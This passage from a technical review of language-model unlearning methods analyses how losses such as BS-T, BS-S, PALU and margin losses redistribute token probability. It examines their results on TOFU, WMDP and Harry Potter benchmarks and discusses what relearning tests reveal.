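| Llama 3.1 8B, retrained | 1.00 | 0.632 |

Forget quality is a p-value, so 0.63 and 0.92 both mean that the test found no clear difference from the retrained model, and the gap between them is weak evidence for ranking the methods. The gain in utility is easier to interpret, but it could come from the flattening, the KL term, or the restriction to a few tokens.

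Zhai and colleagues varied $K$ separately, applying the loss to the whole answer. With $K = 1$, utility fell to about 0.0001. It recovered as $K$ grew but improved little beyond $K = 5,000$. They explain the collapse by probability moving to synonyms. Such a shift in the forget answers could explain a failure to forget, but it should hardly affect utility, which is measured on other text. The experiment shows that the number of flattened tokens matters, but not that synonyms are the reason.

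Another test uses the model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. A score of 0.5 means the guess is no better than chance, and a lower score means the forget answers tend to have higher loss than unseen ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, PALU scored 0.14 and the retrained model scored 0.36. PALU made the forget answers less likely than they would have been if the model had never trained on them, and an observer could use these unusually low probabilities to detect what the model had unlearned.

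### Replacement answers and fixed margins

The most explicit way to choose where the probability goes is to train the model on new answers. In ReLearn, Xu and colleagues rewrite the answers to the forget questions so that they stay on topic but omit the private details, then fine-tune the model on them. They report that the model forgets the details and still writes fluently.

Ordinary training on a replacement answer raises only the replacement token's logit at each position, not those of unintended competitors. However, it directly trains the model only on the contexts that appear in that answer. If the answer never includes the words "Sven Eriksson resides at", the old address may still be the most likely continuation of that phrase, because training affects its probability only through shared parameters.

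A loss can also act on the margin between the target and its strongest competitor. In a simple version,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max(0,\; z_y - z_m + \delta)$$

each step lowers the target's logit and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, leaves all others alone, and stops when the gap reaches $\delta$. The retrained model measured by Yin and colleagues suggests a value of about 4 at the most uncertain position of an answer, which makes the runner-up 55 times as likely as the target. This loss has the same recipient as the inverted hinge loss, but it avoids the enormous gap that GA produces.

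### Pushing down the alternatives as well

Li and colleagues, by contrast, designed two losses that lower the probability of likely alternatives, including the runner-up, along with that of the memorized answer. They did so because their likelihood-band experiment had shown likely alternatives gaining probability. They call these alternatives "model beliefs", meaning the tokens or answers in which the model has most confidence.

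The token version, BS-T (for bootstrapping), divides the downward push between the target and the model's $k$ most likely tokens. Let $P_k$ be the total probability of those $k$ tokens, which include the target as long as it is likely enough. The share of the push that goes to token $v$ is

$$t_v = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{1}[v = y] + \lambda\,\frac{p_v}{P_k}\,\mathbf{1}[v \in \text{top } k]$$

where $\lambda$ is the mixing weight. The loss at the position is

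$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \sum_v t_v \log p_v$$

and training treats the shares $t_v$ as constants. With $\lambda = 0$ this is GA.

The shares sum to one, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is $t_v - p_v$. A step of size $s$ changes the logit by $s(p_v - t_v)$. For a competitor among the top $k$,

$$\Delta z_i = s\,p_i\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{P_k}\right)$$

and for a competitor outside the top $k$ it is $s\,p_i$, as under GA. The logit of a top-$k$ competitor therefore still rises unless the mixing weight exceeds the total probability of the top $k$.

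Li and colleagues' theorem comparing the two losses has inconsistent signs. It gives the derivatives as $p_v - t_v$, which is the form for the negated loss, but then states that BS-T adds $\lambda p_v/P_k$ to GA's derivative for a top-$k$ competitor. With the printed derivatives, BS-T would subtract that amount. The statement is correct if both derivatives are taken of the loss that training minimizes, but even then the added term usually reduces the competitor's rise without reversing it.

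For Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU, the chosen values were $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$. Under the formula, competitors would fall only where the top ten tokens together had less than 20 percent of the probability. A model that has memorized an answer usually gives nearly all its probability to far fewer than ten tokens. Even with $\lambda = 0.6$, the largest value in the search, the threshold would be 60 percent.

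The table shows the logit changes in the four-token example with $k = 3$ and $s = 1$, where the top three tokens have 95 percent:

| Mixing weight | "Historical" (target) | "Romance" | "Science" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (GA) | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | −0.18 | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.05 |

A higher mixing weight slows the rise of "Romance", but it also slows the fall of "Historical". For each unit the target's logit falls, the logit of "Romance" rises by 0.63 under GA and by 0.60 with a mixing weight of 0.2. If the top $k$ tokens have all the probability, BS-T is GA with every logit change multiplied by $1-\lambda$. The push on the target approaches $1-\lambda$ as the target's probability approaches zero, so it does not fade.

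In the training curves, both the memorized answers and their likely alternatives lost probability steadily under BS-T, without the early rise seen under GA. The formula does not predict this difference. Shared parameters might explain it, because the alternative answers contain many of the same words as the memorized ones, but this also applies to GA. The two sets of curves may also come from different models, since Li and colleagues introduce the GA experiments with a 1-billion-parameter model and the BS-T comparison with an 8-billion-parameter one.

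A smaller forget push alone cannot easily explain BS-T's benefit. Reducing the push by a fifth changes the balance between the forget and retain terms as much as raising GradDiff's retain weight from 1 to 1.25, and Li and colleagues had already tried weights from 0.5 to 10. To separate the causes, they could run GradDiff on the same model with the forget term multiplied by 0.8 and record $P_k$ at every position during BS-T. If $P_k$ rarely fell below $\lambda$, something other than a reversed push on the alternatives would have to explain the improvement.

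### Whole answers as extra targets

The sequence version, BS-S, adds complete alternative answers to the forget set. During training, the current model generates $N$ answers to each forget question, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-S}} = (1-\lambda_S)\,\mathcal{L}(\text{original answers}) + \lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}(\text{generated answers})$$

$\mathcal{L}$ can be any unlearning loss, and BS-T is the default. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues used $\lambda_S = 0.6$ and four generated answers per question.

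If the model begins with "She" instead of "Hsiao Yun-Hwa", BS-T has no forget position after "She". BS-S fills this gap by using generated answers, so "She mainly writes in English" can itself become a target. Generated text also supplies targets for repeated words, as in the second stage of unlikelihood training. If a model starts to repeat "always", its output contains examples of "always" for the loss to push down.

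The loss still does not specify what should replace the answers it penalises. Each generated answer loses probability to outputs outside the current sample, so prolonged training could suppress all the sensible answers and leave strange ones. Some of the printed examples fit this prediction. Asked for Xin Lee Williams's other book, the BS-S model invented "The Streetpiece That Split", and its answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language broke down into a chain of hyphenated words. The BS-T model wrote, fluently but falsely, that her works are mostly in "the Taiwanese dialect".

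Neither method removed every fact in the examples. When asked whether Aysha Al-Hashim's books were available in languages other than English, both models still answered correctly that they were available in, or translated into, many languages, but no longer named the languages.

Li and colleagues also ran BS-S with different losses, which allows a more direct test of redistribution. If likely alternatives were the main problem, adding them to the forget set should help with every loss. The table shows the overall score for forgetting 10 percent of TOFU with the 8-billion-parameter model, calculated as the harmonic mean of the memorization score and the combined score for general performance and fluency.

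| Loss | Alone | Inside BS-S |
|---|---|---|
| GA with retain term | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The gains are small, and NPO shows none at this precision, although its paraphrases motivated the design. The choice of loss matters much more than the additional answers. However, the overall score includes only one fixed paraphrase per question, so it could miss a reduction in other rewordings.

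### Results on TOFU, hazardous knowledge and books

The full comparison on TOFU uses the same overall score:

| Method | 1B, forget 10% | 8B, forget 10% | 8B, forget 5% | 8B, forget 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Retrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

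BS-S scored highest of the unlearning methods in all four settings. Its lead over NPO was only 0.01 to 0.07, and the table gives no spread across repeated runs. BS-T did not always beat NPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, when 5 percent of the authors were to be forgotten, BS-T scored 0.55 and NPO scored 0.57.

The difference is clearer on WMDP, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, on which random guessing gets about 25 percent right. Li and colleagues tested Zephyr on it.

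| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64% | 45% | 58% |
| GradDiff | 27% | 28% | 43% |
| NPO | 27% | 30% | 44% |
| BS-T | 26% | 28% | 52% |
| BS-S | 26% | 27% | 54% |
| RMU | 29% | 27% | 55% |

BS-S kept 10 points more general knowledge than NPO at about the same level of forgetting. RMU, which disturbs hidden states and does not control which tokens gain probability, kept slightly more than BS-S. Controlling the competing tokens is therefore not necessary for reducing this kind of damage. Multiple-choice accuracy also does not show whether the model would explain the same hazardous facts in its own words.

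On a benchmark made from the Harry Potter books, both versions scored zero for reproducing the text and for answering questions about it, while the retrained model scored 0.14 and 0.30. Li and colleagues describe the zeros as complete forgetting, but scoring below the retrained model suggests that unlearning had damaged both versions' ability to respond to these questions at all. BS-S scored 0.39 on the questions it was supposed to retain, compared with 0.69 for the retrained model.

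### Replacement or leak

The inverted hinge loss promotes the token that BS-T is designed to restrain. Either choice can be right depending on the position, and probability alone is not enough to tell which. In "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English", the runner-up to "English" might be "Mandarin", and promoting it would replace the fact with a false claim. At the start of the sentence, the runner-up to her name might be "She", and promoting it would only begin a paraphrase.

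Restricting the loss to sensitive tokens, as PALU does, avoids the second case but not synonyms or respellings within the sensitive phrase, such as "HinaAmeen" for "Hina Ameen". PROD, which shares probability proportionally, has a related weakness. It takes the competitors' probabilities from a model trained on the forget text, so if that training made a close variant of the answer likely, PROD preserves the variant's advantage over the other competitors.

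Which tokens should gain probability also depends on the purpose of unlearning. If the runner-up token begins a paraphrase of the forgotten text, making it more likely is acceptable for copyrighted text but can leak personal data. In both cases, the natural target would be the distribution of a model retrained without the forgotten text, but computing it requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid.

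The inverted hinge loss concentrates probability on one token and PALU spreads it over thousands, yet both reportedly limit damage to the rest of the model. In both, the push ends or fades at some point. For the collapse into repeated words, stopping or easing the push may therefore matter more than which tokens receive the probability, although PROD's collapse with a changing reference shows that a poor choice of tokens can still do harm. For paraphrases, the choice of tokens should matter more, but the evidence is mainly selected answers and scores from a judge whose scale is ambiguous.

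Researchers could run a cleaner experiment with PROD's loss by training several copies of a model towards fixed distributions that all give the target zero probability and differ only in how they divide the probability among other tokens. It could go to the runner-up, to the leading competitors in proportion to their probabilities, to ten competitors equally, or to the tokens favoured by a retrained model. If the copies used the same loss, stopping rule and training data, any difference in paraphrases or repetition would come from how the probability was divided.

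### Relearning

Better answers do not show that the model no longer encodes the forgotten facts. Every loss described here depends on output probabilities or logits, so a change in the last layers can satisfy it. PALU also omits most of each sensitive phrase from the forget loss. If a user supplies the first three tokens of a phrase, the model may complete the rest, because training never directly lowered the probabilities of the later tokens in that context.

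Relearning tests check for such remaining knowledge by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a few forget examples and then asking it about the others. On TOFU, the examples cannot teach the model facts about authors they do not mention. When Yin and colleagues used 20 examples, the collapsed GA model recovered far less than the NPO model. A less fluent model can therefore be more resistant to relearning, and neither fluency nor resistance is enough to demonstrate removal.

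A margin loss might improve the relearning result without removing the fact from the model. If the target's logit trails its competitor's by 1, a small rise makes the target the top prediction again. If it trails by 4, the same fine-tuning may not be enough, even when the hidden state encodes the fact just as clearly. Researchers would need to fine-tune for longer and compare how quickly each model recovers the fact.

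Li and colleagues did not run a relearning test on BS-T or BS-S. Jiang and colleagues report that PROD resisted prompts designed to bring back the forgotten code, but such prompts leave the weights unchanged and are a weaker test than further training.

The retrained model should go through the same relearning. It would learn the style of TOFU answers from the 20 examples and gain some ROUGE-L even without any information about the other authors. Only recovery beyond the retrained model's would be evidence that the forgotten facts had stayed in the weights.
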